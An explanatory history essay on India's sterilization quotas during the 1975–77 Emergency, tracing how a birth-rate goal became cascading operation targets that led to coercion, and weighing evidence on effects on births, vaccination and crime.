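# India's sterilization quotas during the Emergency (1975–77) as an example of target-setting failure

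## Why India counted sterilizations before the Emergency

During the Emergency, from 25 June 1975 to 21 March 1977, Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties in India and censored the press. Hindi speakers still call it *nasbandi ka vakt*, the time of sterilization. Surgeons sterilized about 8.2 million people in the year from April 1976, according to official figures in *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India*, a history of Indian birth control policy. Three-quarters of the operations were vasectomies, performed on men, and the rest were tubectomies, performed on women. Officials' pay and posts depended on meeting sterilization quotas, and many resorted to pressure and force. In March 1977 voters removed Gandhi's Congress party from national government for the first time since independence.

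The government wanted to slow population growth and thereby reduce poverty, but it ended up counting sterilizations. Most of that shift happened before 1975, under ordinary elected governments that insisted throughout that the programme was voluntary.

### From clinics to operations

India took up family planning in 1952, in its first economic Five-Year Plan, and was the first developing country to do so, according to Visaria's *Population policy*. According to Srinivasan's *Population Policies and Programmes Since Independence* (1998), the planners wanted a birth rate low enough to stabilize the population at a level the economy could support, but they gave no figure. They budgeted Rs 6.5 million, of which the government spent about Rs 1.5 million. The health minister, Rajkumari Amrit Kaur, a follower of Mahatma Gandhi, opposed all contraceptives. The programme relied on clinics, on the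 assumption that couples already wanted contraception and would come for it. By 1961 India had 4,165 clinics, up from 147 five years earlier, but few people came.

R. A. Gopalaswami, who ran the 1951 census and then became the top civil servant in Madras, worked out the arithmetic behind the later programme. He called fourth and later births "improvident maternity". By his estimate, seven vasectomies a year for every 1,000 people, kept up for ten years, would prevent all such births and cut the birth rate by 40 per cent. Srinivasan finds the calculation crude but not wrong. It comes to about three million operations a year for the 439 million Indians counted in the 1961 census. Surgeons performed 105,000 in 1961, according to *Achievements of Family Planning Programme*, a table from the statistics ministry (MOSPI). Madras had begun paying men who came for a vasectomy in the late 1950s to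 close this gap, and other states copied it.

In 1962 the government set a target of lowering the birth rate from around 40 births a year per 1,000 people to 25 by 1972. *India's Population Policy*, a World Bank working paper (Gulhati 1977), dates the first firm deadline to 1966 instead. Governments kept missing the deadline and moving it, first to 1975–76, then to 1978–79, and then to 1983–84.

Officials could not easily use the birth rate to manage family planning work. The census was taken once every ten years, the sample survey behind India's annual rates began only in the 1960s, and no official could tell a village nurse how much her work had changed the number of births in her district. Sterilizations were easier to count because each was performed on one day on a named person, and a clerk could record it that evening. Sterilization is also permanent, so the patient has to agree only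 once.

In April 1966 the government set up a separate Department of Family Planning. Gulhati writes that the department used "a series of mechanical calculations" to derive from the national birth-rate goal how many people each state had to recruit that year for each method of contraception. States divided these targets among districts, districts among health centres, and health centres among individual workers. The department received very little information back from the lower levels. By the early 1970s workers who missed their quotas were already losing salary, and some lost their jobs, though a paper in the files of UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, describes the programme as "a voluntary programme unbacked by any force".

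The first method India promoted on a mass scale was the intrauterine device (IUD), a loop that a doctor inserts in the womb. The Population Council, which John D. Rockefeller III had founded to slow world population growth, gave India a million of them. Doctors inserted about 813,000 in 1965–66 and 910,000 the next year, well short of the targets, so in October 1966 the health ministry began paying states for each procedure. Prakash's *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate* gives the rates as Rs 11 for an IUD insertion, Rs 30 for a vasectomy and Rs 40 for a tubectomy. States could split the money among the patient, the medical staff and the "motivator" who had brought the patient in. Officials called this recruiting "motivation", a term that came to cover persuasion, payment and threats.

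The IUD drive then collapsed. The devices had arrived unsterilized, with one inserter for every twenty devices. Doctors worked fast in camps and vans, and many women who bled or had pain afterwards got no follow-up. Word spread, and insertions fell to 479,000 by 1968–69. Officials blamed rumour. Meanwhile, sterilizations doubled from 887,000 in 1966–67 to 1.84 million the next year, and the programme came to measure all its work in sterilizations. The ministry figures that Srinivasan reprints give spending per "sterilization equivalent", and they fit a rule that counted three IUDs, or eighteen regular condom users, as one sterilization.

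### Foreign money and food aid

How much of this came from abroad is disputed. Visaria holds that Indian concern about births in the 1940s and early 1950s was "entirely indigenous", and Indian economists were writing books on the subject before independence. The large sums from abroad came later. The Ford Foundation, an American charity, made its first major grant to the health ministry, $300,000, in 1959. For the Third Plan (1961–66), its staff proposed $12 million and its board approved $5 million, which at the exchange rate of the time was less than a tenth of India's own family planning budget for those years.

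Ford's influence was larger than its share of the funding. It placed consultants inside the health ministry, and in 1965 a Population Council employee reported hearing from several Indians that the government did whatever Ford told it to in family planning. This is hearsay, though it was reported by an employee of one of Ford's allies. Advisers from Ford, the UN and the World Bank all recommended the incentive payments that the ministry adopted in 1966.

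The strongest pressure came through food aid. The monsoon failed in consecutive years in the mid-1960s, India needed American grain, and President Lyndon Johnson insisted on linking food aid to population control. Indira Gandhi, who became prime minister in 1966, discussed the matter with him in the United States. No record of their conversations exists beyond Johnson's report that India's government had agreed that food and population were intertwined. Soon after her return, she accepted a committee's proposals for reviving the IUD drive. Prakash reads this as the result of American leverage, and the timing fits. But Gandhi needed little convincing, since as a minister in the previous government she had already pressed for cash payments to women who took the IUD.

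### The vasectomy camps

In December 1970, S. S. Krishnakumar, the collector (chief administrator) of Ernakulam district in Kerala, organized a mass vasectomy camp with publicity, free transport, gifts and what its promoters called a festive atmosphere. Surgeons there performed more than 15,000 vasectomies in a month. At a second camp, in July 1971, surgeons performed more than 63,000, which was 42 per cent of Kerala's total for the year. Payments rose from Rs 86 a head at the first camp to Rs 114 at the second. Most men who went to such camps were labourers, and most earned less than Rs 100 a month.

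Other districts copied the model, and national sterilizations rose from 1.3 million in 1970–71 to 3.1 million in 1972–73, about the yearly number that Gopalaswami's formula had implied a decade earlier. (The first figure covers both sexes in the official table, although Prakash gives both figures as operations on men.)

The camps also brought in recruiters from outside the health service. The collector and his staff controlled land revenue, credit and farm supplies, and Gulhati notes that they could pressure villagers in ways that a family planning worker could not. For one camp in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh, the collector sent police vehicles to find men and bring them in.

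Prakash, following the historian Marika Vicziany, argues that these operations were not voluntary, because people accepted surgery out of destitution and could not easily refuse the powerful local figures who came to fetch them. His main evidence is drought. In famine-stricken Bihar, 100,000 people came forward for an IUD or a sterilization in 1966–67, and 200,000 did the next year. But payments had just begun nationwide, and sterilizations doubled across the whole country over the same period, so hunger cannot explain all of the rise. Stronger evidence comes from the aftermath of the 1973 oil crisis, when the government cut the budget and withdrew incentives, and the ministry's count of sterilization equivalents fell from about 3.4 million to about 1.2 million in a year. The camps also lost funding, so the loss of payments may not be the only cause, but a settled wish for smaller families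 would not have disappeared that fast.

### What an operation stood for

An operation in a register was a proxy, a quantity that people measure and pursue in place of the goal that matters to them. To get from the register to less poverty, a planner had to assume all of the following:

1. The operation took place, on the person described in the record.
2. That person would otherwise have had more children.
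3. Enough such operations would lower the birth rate, and population growth with it.
4. Slower growth would make Indians less poor.

Evidence against the first two was available before 1970. In one district of Uttar Pradesh, records for 1966 listed 14 per cent of vasectomized men as over fifty, but a researcher who checked on the spot found that 49 per cent were. A survey of seven districts of the same state in 1968–69 found that 62 per cent of the men had a wife aged 38 or more, five or more children, or both. Such couples were near the end of childbearing anyway. They were also the easiest to persuade, and each counted as much towards a quota as a couple aged twenty-five. Uttar Pradesh had one of the weakest programmes in India, so these shares probably overstate the national problem.

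The effect of the operations on population growth was harder to judge. The birth rate fell from about 45 per 1,000 in the 1950s to between 40 and 42 in the 1960s, and Gulhati gives the programme some of the credit but concedes that nobody could measure how much. But death rates fell too, and the 1971 census showed that the population had grown by 24.8 per cent in ten years, compared with 21.5 per cent in the decade before. Visaria argues that growth is the wrong measure of a birth control programme because better health care will hide its results. Officials took the census as proof of failure, and Srinivasan attributes the harshness of 1976 partly to their frustration.

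Few people in government questioned whether slower population growth would reduce poverty. *Fading out of Neo-Malthusianism in India* (Kulkarni, 2016) describes the dissent as feeble. Some of it came from village women, who told Dhanvanthi Rama Rau, head of the Family Planning Association of India, that children worked the fields and were their parents' only support in old age. Rama Rau had no good reply. If the women were right, large families were partly a result of poverty, and a sterilized labourer with no pension could end up worse off. New seed varieties raised the wheat harvest by 150 per cent within five years, which weakened the old argument that population growth would cause famine, just as the sterilization camps were growing.

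### The Emergency and the policy of April 1976

In April 1975 the Central Family Planning Council resolved to revive sterilization with higher payments. In June the Allahabad High Court found Indira Gandhi guilty of malpractice in the 1971 election, and Jayaprakash Narayan, who led a mass movement against corruption, called on her to resign. The opposition rallied in Delhi on 25 June. Shortly before midnight the government declared the Emergency, citing a threat to internal stability.

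During the Emergency, the government banned strikes and public meetings, censored newspapers and jailed thousands of people, many of them political opponents. It also suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review a detention. These measures made family planning drives harder to resist. The earlier IUD drive had failed because women heard about the injuries and stayed away, and the government had to accept that. After June 1975, newspapers could not freely report abuses, and citizens under pressure from an official had little hope of help from a court.

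Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's younger son, took charge of the campaign without holding any government post. His power came from his closeness to his mother and from the party. He led the Youth Congress, which made family planning a main part of its platform, and his Four-Point Programme, later Five-Point, included family planning among its development goals. He pursued family planning alongside urban slum clearance. The chief ministers who ran the states competed to please him with higher sterilization numbers.

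The health minister, Karan Singh, issued the formal policy on 16 April 1976. Two years earlier, at a UN conference in Bucharest, he had called development the best contraceptive. In *Population Policy Statement by Dr. Karan Singh* (1976), he still tied population control to the removal of poverty, which he called the "real enemy", but he now argued that waiting for education and economic growth to lower births was "not a practical solution". He kept the goal of 25 births per 1,000 people but moved the deadline to 1984.

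Singh did not rule out compulsion. He asserted, without evidence, that the public was ready for "much more stringent measures". He said the central government would not pass a compulsory sterilization law "at least for the time being" because there were too few clinics and administrators. Any state that felt ready could pass its own law, and he advised applying it after three children, to all citizens regardless of caste or creed. Maharashtra's legislature passed such a bill in August 1976, but the President never assented to it, and no compulsory sterilization law took effect during the Emergency.

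The rest of the policy was about incentives. Singh set out payments for sterilization from 1 May of Rs 150 for a person with two living children or fewer, Rs 100 for a person with three and Rs 70 for a person with four or more. This was a sensible way to adjust for the weakness of a simple count of sterilizations, since it paid most for the operations likely to prevent the most births. But officials still had to produce a given number of operations, whoever the patients were. Singh also reserved eight per cent of central plan aid to the states for performance in family planning, and froze their seats in parliament on the basis of the 1971 census until 2001, so that a state could no longer gain seats by increasing its population.

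The central government relied on funding because it had little legal power over family planning. The constitution's *Seventh Schedule*, which divides powers, reserves public health and hospitals to the states (Government of India, 2023). The 1976 Forty-second Amendment put "Population control and family planning" on the Concurrent List, which let both parliament and the states legislate on it (Tax Management India). That change came into force only on 3 January 1977 (CaseMine, *Constitution (42nd Amendment) Act, 1976*, 1976). By the end of October 1976, the states had already reported nearly five million sterilizations for the year.

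## How a national target turned into forced operations

For the year from April 1976, India's health ministry gave the states and territories a combined target of 4,255,500 sterilizations. The year before, it had asked for 2,485,000, and surgeons had performed slightly more than that. Pelras and Renk (2022), in *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*, could not find the exact formula for each state's share, but they know it included population, the rural share, funding, economic development, female literacy and past shortfalls. So the ministry's targets bore some relation to what a state could manage, but many of the people who had to deliver the operations were working to other, larger targets.

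The best record of how this happened comes from the Shah Commission, the official inquiry into abuses of the Emergency. The next government, formed by Indira Gandhi's rivals, appointed it in May 1977 under J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice. Gandhi complained that it was one-sided and politically motivated, according to Ashoka University's *Catalogue of the Papers of Shah Commission*. But on quotas and penalties the commission relied heavily on officials' own letters, rules and minutes, which are hard to dismiss.

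### The states raise their targets

The health ministry warned the states that they would find the year's sterilization targets difficult, but some states then raised them. Uttar Pradesh raised its target from 400,000 to 1.5 million, Bihar doubled its target to 600,000, and Punjab went from 46,500 to about 250,000. *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power*, a conference paper based on the commission's reports, puts the overall increase at almost 112 per cent, for a total target of roughly nine million operations.

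The chief ministers had good reason to compete for Sanjay Gandhi's favour. His mother had handpicked many of those in the north, and some risked losing their jobs if they disappointed the central government. Civil servants were afraid of him too. An official who crossed him could expect a transfer to a bad post, or even arrest under a security law that let the government hold people indefinitely. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) reports that he also toured the districts and pressed local officials for results. A chief minister who only met the ministry's target looked no keener than those in neighbouring states, and announcing a higher one was easy because nurses and schoolteachers would have to meet it.

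The central government encouraged states to exceed their targets. Its officials wrote to states that had already done so, congratulating them and urging them to carry on, according to Scott's account in *Gender and Power* of articles the journalist Bernard Levin published in 1978. A Reuters dispatch from Delhi called the targets "something of a national game". Officials probably kept urging states on because nobody had defined how many sterilizations would be too many. The birth-rate goal was still a long way off, so exceeding a target looked like good news. In September 1976 alone, surgeons sterilized 1.7 million people, as many as in an average year of the previous decade.

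### Quotas for nurses, teachers and police

In a typical state, the top civil servant in the chief minister's office gave each district magistrate a number, and the magistrate divided it among subordinates. The commission described the process in detail for Andhra Pradesh, which had raised its target from 400,000 to 600,000 and split it among 22 districts. Each primary health centre had to produce 75 cases a month and each teaching hospital 300. A medical officer had to find 375 people in ten months, a health visitor 100 and a nurse-midwife 50. At a meeting on 25 June 1976, the state's chief secretary extended the drive to teachers and lecturers, who each had to supply 20 cases a year, for a total of 100,000.

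Other states also used staff from outside the health service, which was too small to meet the new targets. In July, Bihar's chief secretary told district magistrates to involve schoolteachers, education officers, village-level workers, supply inspectors and municipal staff. States divided the work differently. Haryana wanted 15 cases a month from everyone, whatever their job, while Assam expected about 83 a month from staff outside the health service and 25 from health workers.

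Officials who missed their quotas faced different penalties in different places:

- **Uttar Pradesh** made it part of every government servant's duties to motivate people for sterilization, and the state could stop the salary or annual increment of anyone who failed.
- **Bihar** stopped the pay of primary school teachers who fell short.
- **Assam** ordered the dismissal of all its underperforming extension educators, who worked in the blocks and districts.
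- **Rajasthan** decided in September 1976 to base district officers' confidential reports, which governed promotion, on the family planning results in their areas.

The Rajasthan rule mattered because it applied to the officials who set the quotas for everyone below them. A magistrate whose promotion depended on the district total had little reason to ask how a teacher had found 20 volunteers. There were also rewards, including gold medals for district officers and police commissioners who met their targets.

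Officials also had to undergo the operation themselves. Haryana ordered eligible employees with three or more children to get sterilized by 31 October 1976, and the rest by the end of the year. Those in the first group who had not complied by 30 November faced disciplinary action. The state's finance secretary added that nobody would be exempt merely because their spouse had an IUD or the couple used condoms. As Scott points out, this made no sense as family planning, since such couples were already avoiding births, but only sterilizations counted towards the quota. The anthropologist Emma Tarlo later collected accounts from Delhi workers who had agreed to a vasectomy to keep their jobs. "I didn't have time to think," one told her, as quoted in The Week's *50 years after Emergency India confronts its sterilisation past* (2025).

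To meet their quotas, officials used people's need for government services and benefits to pressure them into sterilization. In August 1976 the deputy health minister told parliament that people who had too many children or refused sterilization could lose access to loans, housing, land, free medical treatment, help with school fees and public jobs. Singh and Vincent add ration cards and irrigation to the list. Some teachers threatened to lower pupils' marks unless a parent had the operation. Railway ticket inspectors offered passengers without tickets a vasectomy as an alternative to a fine or jail, and most of those who could not afford a ticket could not pay the fine either. Contractors on building sites told labourers to have a vasectomy or lose the day's wage.

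In some states the police had quotas of their own, and in Karnataka a senior officer had his men use a law against begging to send arrested beggars to hospital for sterilization. Elsewhere the police accompanied other officials on village visits. A conference of senior Haryana police officers in late October 1976 advised going in with too many men rather than too few, because a large force was often enough to break resistance.

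The quotas help explain why three-quarters of the patients were men. A vasectomy was quicker than a tubectomy and needed less aftercare, and officials could pick men up in the street without entering anyone's home. At two of Bombay's busiest railway stations, staff steered young men coming off the trains into vasectomy booths unless they carried a card showing they had already had the operation.

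### Targets and results

The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), a reply to a question in parliament, includes the commission's table of targets and results. The last column below is calculated from those figures.

| State or territory | Sterilizations, 1975–76 | Central target, 1976–77 | Sterilizations, 1976–77 | Per cent of target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delhi | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 | 478 |
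| Haryana | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 | 427 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 374 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 | 209 |
| Maharashtra | 611,000 | 562,000 | 833,000 | 148 |
| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 | 93 |
| Jammu and Kashmir | 9,502 | 31,000 | 15,794 | 51 |
| All India | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 191 |

The national total was 91 per cent above the target. (Scott writes that India exceeded the target by 190 per cent, but that would have taken more than twelve million operations.) Of the 29 states and territories with targets, only six missed their own targets.

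Other sources give slightly higher totals, such as Singh and Vincent's 8.3 million. This is partly because the commission's figure for Karnataka stops at 28 February 1977, a month before the end of the financial year. At Karnataka's average pace, the missing month would add about 44,000 operations, which is too few to close the gap. The commission was probably also working from provisional returns, since its table gives round thousands for seven of the larger states.

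The percentages are only a rough guide to how hard each state pushed. Haryana's looks especially high partly because the ministry had cut its target from the previous year's 74,300. Maharashtra's looks modest because its officials had already delivered almost twice their target in 1975–76. Still, the states that exceeded their targets by the most also had the most complaints. Pelras and Renk split 16 large states into two halves by how far they had exceeded their targets. The upper half accounted for 82 per cent of complaints about family planning and 88 per cent of reports that unmarried people had been sterilized, but only 54 per cent of deaths.

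The geography also fits the account of chief ministers competing for Sanjay Gandhi's approval. His influence was strongest in Delhi and nearby states such as Haryana and Madhya Pradesh, and weakest where Congress had powerful local leaders or depended on a regional ally, as in Kerala. Kerala, the home of the Ernakulam camps, still increased its sterilization total by a third in 1976–77, but Haryana multiplied its total by four and Madhya Pradesh by nine.

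Local officials had to answer for their own state's target, which could be much higher than the central one. Uttar Pradesh reached 209 per cent of its central target but only 56 per cent of the 1.5 million it had set itself. A teacher there could lose pay for missing a quota even after the state had performed twice as many sterilizations as the ministry wanted. The pressure therefore did not ease when the country passed four million operations.

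### Delhi's municipal hospitals

A lieutenant governor, Krishan Chand, ran Delhi's administration instead of a chief minister, and Sanjay Gandhi dealt directly with Chand's officials. John Dayal and Ajoy Bose write in *For Reasons of State* (1977), in a chapter excerpted by Scroll.in, that Delhi was already ahead of the states in sterilizations but Haryana was catching up. Two prominent campaigners promised to raise the city's total to 300,000, about ten times the target the central government had set.

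In June 1976 Chand ended free treatment in government hospitals for most large families. The municipal corporation, which ran many of the city's hospitals and clinics, posted its own version of the order with a deadline of 8 June. Outpatients would pay Rs 5 and inpatients Rs 10 a day. Patients were exempt if they showed a ration card listing no more than two children. Those with more than two needed a certificate showing that one spouse had been sterilized, and the corporation would assume that anyone without a ration card had more than two. The rules also covered employees of the corporation and of the water, sewage and electricity services.

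A second order required municipal officials to fill a sterilization quota from their own staff and then to bring in other people. The health department had to produce 1,300 cases in the last two weeks of April. Staff who missed their quotas got no salary.

Under the two orders, hospital employees needed sterilization cases and sick people needed certificates. At Hindu Rao Hospital, staff set up a table in the car park and canvassed the queue for outpatient treatment. One morning in August they stopped a feverish man who had come for medicine and told him he had to agree to a vasectomy first. He was over 55, and his wife had died in the same hospital five days earlier. A senior doctor sent the staff away and let the man in without charge. Nobody can now check the dialogue in Dayal and Bose's account of this scene, but it is what one would expect from the orders they quote.

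The campaign also lowered the quality of surgery. At Kasturba Hospital, which served many Muslim women in the old city, doctors performed 425 tubectomies in 15 days in September 1975, which the lieutenant governor's office announced as a record. For another camp that December, the administration raised the motivator's fee from Rs 2 to Rs 10 per woman. A member of the surgical team recalled 75 to 100 operations on most days, with two or sometimes three women to a bed. The hospital ran out of clean gowns, and most nurses did not change their clothes between patients. About one patient in ten came back with an infected wound, and the team member said more than ten women died during the hospital's sterilization drives.

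### The raid on Uttawar

In Uttawar, a mostly Muslim village in Haryana about 90 kilometres from Delhi, around 800 people refused to cooperate with the sterilization campaign. Minutes found by the Shah Commission show that officials considered the village troublesome. The authorities cut off electricity in the area and registered false cases of firearm possession against villagers. Residents asked the administration to wait until after the harvest. In The Tribune's *Forced sterilisation haunts Palwal village decades after Emergency*, elders recall months of pressure from officials and police, who eventually told them that sterilization was mandatory and that "targets had to be met".

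On 6 November 1976, ten days after the Haryana police conference, armed police surrounded the village while people slept. (Scott dates the raid to 6 December, but other accounts agree on November.) According to a March 1977 newspaper report quoted in Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations*, the police used loudspeakers to order every male above 15 to gather at the bus stop on the main road, then searched the houses for anyone hiding. They sent many of the men to a police station for interrogation and took about 180 others to family planning centres for vasectomies.

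One man told the commission that he had pleaded with the staff because he had only one child, a daughter. Several medical workers confirmed that the doctor at first refused to operate on him, then gave way under police pressure. A doctor testified that civil officers "habitually brushed aside objections raised by doctors" because they were so keen to meet their quotas. Another villager, Mohammad Deenu, says he came forward so that younger men could escape.

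The commission's evidence, as Scott reports it, supports the figure of about 180 operations. Popular accounts often say 800, apparently confusing the number of operations with the number of people who had refused. The 180 operations added very little to Haryana's total of 222,000 for the year, so the officials' main motive was probably to punish the village and discourage others from holding out. The commission concluded that they had "planned deliberately" to raid Uttawar because its people would not submit.

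Uttawar was an extreme case, but officials used force elsewhere too. In October 1976, after riots against the campaign broke out in Muzaffarnagar, a town in Uttar Pradesh, police seized rickshaw drivers and stallholders and forced them to have vasectomies. Two days later, as the riots continued, police rounded up more people, including two men over 75 and two boys under 18.

### Who was taken, and who paid to avoid it

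Officials generally treated unmarried people, people over 55 and people with fewer than two children as ineligible for sterilization. The commission received evidence that people from all three groups had been sterilized, including 548 complaints about unmarried people. It also received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. One father from a village on the edge of Delhi complained that officials had sterilized his unmarried son, who could not speak. Another father, from Punjab, reported that his son had killed himself after being sterilized in Delhi.

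These figures count reports and are not estimates of the true totals. A labourer's family had to hear about the inquiry and get a complaint to it, so many cases must be missing. But surgery may not have caused every death reported after it. The tallies also vary between sources. Pelras and Renk, citing the commission's final report, give 1,690 deaths and 110,701 reports of operations on ineligible people. They count 9,566 complaints of compulsion, while the conference paper gives about 600 complaints about family planning in all.

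The poor were most exposed because they depended most on rations, free clinics and daily wages. Dayal and Bose, also quoted in Outlook India, name Dalits (the castes once treated as untouchable) and Muslims as the real victims in Delhi. The commission's table is not broken down by caste or religion, so it cannot show how far officials singled out either group. Pelras and Renk cite contemporary intelligence reports that Muslims and tribal communities were particular targets, and the choice of Uttawar is consistent with that.

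According to a paper by the Socio-Legal Information Centre, a legal rights group, raiding parties let off prosperous men who were clearly eligible for sterilization. Some of these men had to find a substitute from a poorer family before they were released.

Officials with quotas to fill also bought cases. The commission's papers include a file on schoolteachers who purchased sterilization cases and motivation certificates, and the file on Haryana also covers the purchase of cases. The system made this trade almost inevitable. Lukšaitė explains in *Documents that matter* that people needed certificates for housing, water pumps, public transport, jobs and even exams, and could earn one either by having the operation or by motivating someone else to have it. In some places officials offered plots of land on the same terms, according to 1619 Education. Several people besides the labourer could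 therefore benefit from one labourer's vasectomy. The office that checked a teacher's quota recorded bought cases as successful motivations too. For a teacher facing months without pay, buying a case could be cheaper than missing the quota, and it was easier than persuading 20 people to have surgery.

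## What the operations did to births, trust and votes

### How far to trust the count

Officials who could lose their pay for missing a quota had a strong incentive to invent operations, and if many did, the total of eight million is unreliable. Singh and Vincent acknowledge this risk but judge that over-reporting was limited. They cite no survey of the people on the registers. They show that a 1986 book of district figures agrees closely with the health ministry's state yearbooks, but an operation invented at a health centre would probably have been counted in both.

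Better evidence comes from the late 1980s, when workers still had targets and could still lose salary or promotion over them. *Target Setting in Family Planning Programme* (Townsend and Khan, 1993) compared official estimates of contraceptive use with a national survey of couples. The official estimate was that 5.5 per cent of couples were using an IUD, but the survey found 1.9 per cent. For sterilization, the official figure was 28.9 per cent and the survey figure was 29.6 per cent. A worker could invent an IUD just by recording it, but a sterilization normally required a surgeon and a payment to the patient. The pressure in 1976 was much greater, so the comparison can't show that the sterilization counts from that year were accurate, but it makes invention on a huge scale less likely. The registers were probably less reliable about who the patients were, since a clerk could make a man eligible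 just by changing his age.

Few patients seem to have chosen the operation freely. Sur (2022), in *The Legacy of Authoritarianism in a Democracy*, cites a 1978 survey of people sterilized during the campaign. Government officials had influenced 72 per cent, friends or relatives had persuaded 9 per cent, and 19 per cent had decided for themselves. Nobody cited payment as a reason, although payments had mattered a great deal in the camps a few years earlier.

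### Births

As in the 1960s, sterilizing couples near the end of childbearing prevented few births. Sterilizing unmarried men also prevented few. Marriage was nearly universal in India, as Gulhati notes, so the woman such a man might have married would usually have had children with someone else.

These cases were a grave wrong to the men concerned, but there were probably too few of them to explain much about the birth rate. The 110,701 reports of ineligible patients come to 1.4 per cent of the year's operations. Even if the true number was several times higher, most patients were married men young enough to have more children. Their average age was about 35, according to ministry reports that Singh and Vincent cite. Coerced operations could also prevent births, because a man whom the police took to a clinic may well have wanted more children, while a volunteer had often decided to stop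 anyway.

The effect on the birth rate was limited mainly because the typical patient already had several children, and such couples have fewer births ahead of them than average. Pelras and Renk put the year's operations at about 8 per cent of couples with a wife aged 15 to 44. If those couples had been having children at the average rate, sterilizing them would have cut the birth rate by about 8 per cent, or roughly three births a year per 1,000 people. If each operation instead prevented one birth over the next ten years, there would be about 800,000 fewer births a year in a country of some 600 million people, a fall of 1.3 per 1,000 compared with the ten or so the government was hoping for.

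Birth rates fell in every state between 1971–76 and 1976–81, but Pelras and Renk see no sign that they fell faster where surgeons had performed more sterilizations. State averages are crude, so this comparison rules out only a large effect on births.

Singh and Vincent looked for the effect in individual households. They classed districts as high-coercion if the rise in the share of couples sterilized between 1975–76 and 1976–77 was steeper than the median, which meant the share had risen to at least 4.4 times its earlier level. They then used a 1986–87 national survey of 54,044 households to count the children born after the campaign began. They compared districts within the same state and adjusted for how many children each family already had.

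Singh and Vincent found no evidence that coercion reduced births on average. In high-coercion districts, households with no children before 1976 later had about 0.09 fewer children, compared with an average of 1.23 for the whole sample. But households that already had three children, the ones officials most wanted to reach, had about 0.16 more. Singh and Vincent suggest that some couples, especially those without a son, hurried to have another child in case the campaign returned. Births in high-coercion districts rose around 1982, when Indira Gandhi was back in power, but that is a long delay for a reaction to 1976, and Singh and Vincent describe the increase as modest and not consistently robust.

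The survey's birth histories were also incomplete, because interviewers listed only the children living in each household and missed those who had died or moved out. Singh and Vincent checked their result against a later survey with fuller histories, covering about 268,000 births, and found a result in the same direction.

Their measure of coercion is a bigger problem. A district scores higher if it went from almost no sterilizations to a few than if it went from many to very many. When they instead used the share of couples sterilized in 1976–77, the result reversed, and families that already had children went on to have fewer additional children where that share was higher. This is a more natural measure of whether operations prevented births, although districts with many sterilizations may also have had better health services and longer-running programmes. Still, Singh and Vincent go too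 far when they write that the programme "had no effect on reducing fertility". More likely, the operations prevented some births, and the reaction against family planning offset part of that reduction.

The official count of sterilizations fell to under one million in 1977–78, less than half its level before the campaign. Use of other contraceptives also dipped. Even Karan Singh, who had issued the 1976 policy, said that family planning had become "a dirty word". In a survey from 1998–99, women in districts where coercion had been high were still 4 to 6 percentage points less likely than other women to have been sterilized.

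The government missed its goal of lowering the birth rate to 25 per 1,000 people by 1984. Townsend and Khan report that the rate stayed at about 35 for most of the 1980s, even though the share of couples using contraception kept rising, reaching 44 per cent in 1991. They attribute this partly to the growing number of women of childbearing age and partly to the fact that couples sterilized under the programme already had 3.5 children on average. They cite an estimate that each percentage-point rise in contraceptive use among couples lowered the birth rate by only 0.18 per 1,000.

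### Vaccination and violence

In 1978 the ministry that had run the sterilization campaign launched a national immunization programme. It relied on many of the same nurse-midwives and community health workers, who now had to persuade parents to have their children vaccinated.

Pelras and Renk used a 1982 survey of rural families to see whether parents had become less willing to vaccinate their children. They compared children born after April 1976 with their older siblings, or with older children in the same village, and found that the gap was wider in states that had exceeded their sterilization targets by more. In a state that had performed twice its target, a younger child's chance of having received any vaccine was about 14 percentage points lower than in a state that had only just met its target, against an average of 75 per cent for the whole sample. For the triple vaccine against diphtheria,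 whooping cough and tetanus, the drop was 7 points, from an average of about 20 per cent.

Pelras and Renk attribute the drop in vaccination to distrust. Clinics and health staff had not become scarcer in the more coercive states. Mothers there breastfed for as long as before, so parents probably had not started to care less about their children's health. Triple vaccination fell by 19 points among children of literate mothers and by 3 points among children of illiterate mothers. Pelras and Renk take this to mean that families who followed the news reacted more strongly.

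The study covers only 16 states, and once Pelras and Renk correct for this, the sibling comparison no longer shows a statistically significant result for the triple vaccine. The result for receiving any vaccine at all is firmer, but it includes smallpox vaccination, which stopped when the disease was eradicated in the late 1970s. If smallpox vaccination had been more common in the coercive states, its end would have reduced vaccination more there, which would look like a loss of trust. The survey had no question about whether parents trusted the health service.

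Sur (2021), in *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?*, argues that the damage lasted forty years. Using a 2015–16 health survey, he estimates that the average state's surge in sterilizations lowered the share of young children with all their vaccines by about 8 percentage points, from a mean of 32 per cent. To separate the campaign's effect from other causes of low vaccination, he uses each state capital's distance from Delhi. This distance predicted sterilizations in 1976–77, when Sanjay Gandhi was pressing nearby states, but not the year before.

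This is much weaker evidence than the comparison of siblings, because distance from Delhi also separates much of the poor north from the better-educated south. In Gulhati's figures from before the campaign, women's literacy rate was nearly five times as high in Kerala as in Uttar Pradesh. A difference of that kind could easily affect vaccination in 2015 even if the Emergency had no effect.

Singh and Vincent argue that the campaign led to more violent crime. They used police records for 199 districts from 1972 to 2013 to compare how crime changed after 1976 in high- and low-coercion districts. The increase in murders was larger in high-coercion districts by about 8 a year per million people, and the increase in reported rapes by about 7. These differences equal 17 and 33 per cent of the average rates over the whole period. They found no similar rise in theft, fraud or most other crimes.

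The murder result is more reliable than the rape result. Police are likely to record most murders, and the murder estimate holds when larger districts are given more weight. With that weighting, the rape estimate shrinks by about two-thirds and is no longer statistically significant. The rise in reported rapes was also concentrated in states with more police, so some of it may reflect better recording.

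Even for murder, the study has only four years of data from before the campaign, which is limited evidence that the districts had been following similar trends. High-coercion districts were also less literate to begin with, although the murder result holds when Singh and Vincent account for this.

The proposed explanation is that the campaign humiliated men and threatened their sense of masculinity, and that its effects passed to the next generation. It depends on the next generation because most people arrested for murder and rape in later decades were too young to have been sterilized in 1976. The evidence for this long chain of causes is thin. In the 1998–99 survey, women in high-coercion districts were more likely to accept wife-beating in some circumstances, but this difference largely disappears when districts in the same state are compared. In 2017–18, men over 45 in high-coercion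 districts reported slightly more dissatisfaction with their lives.

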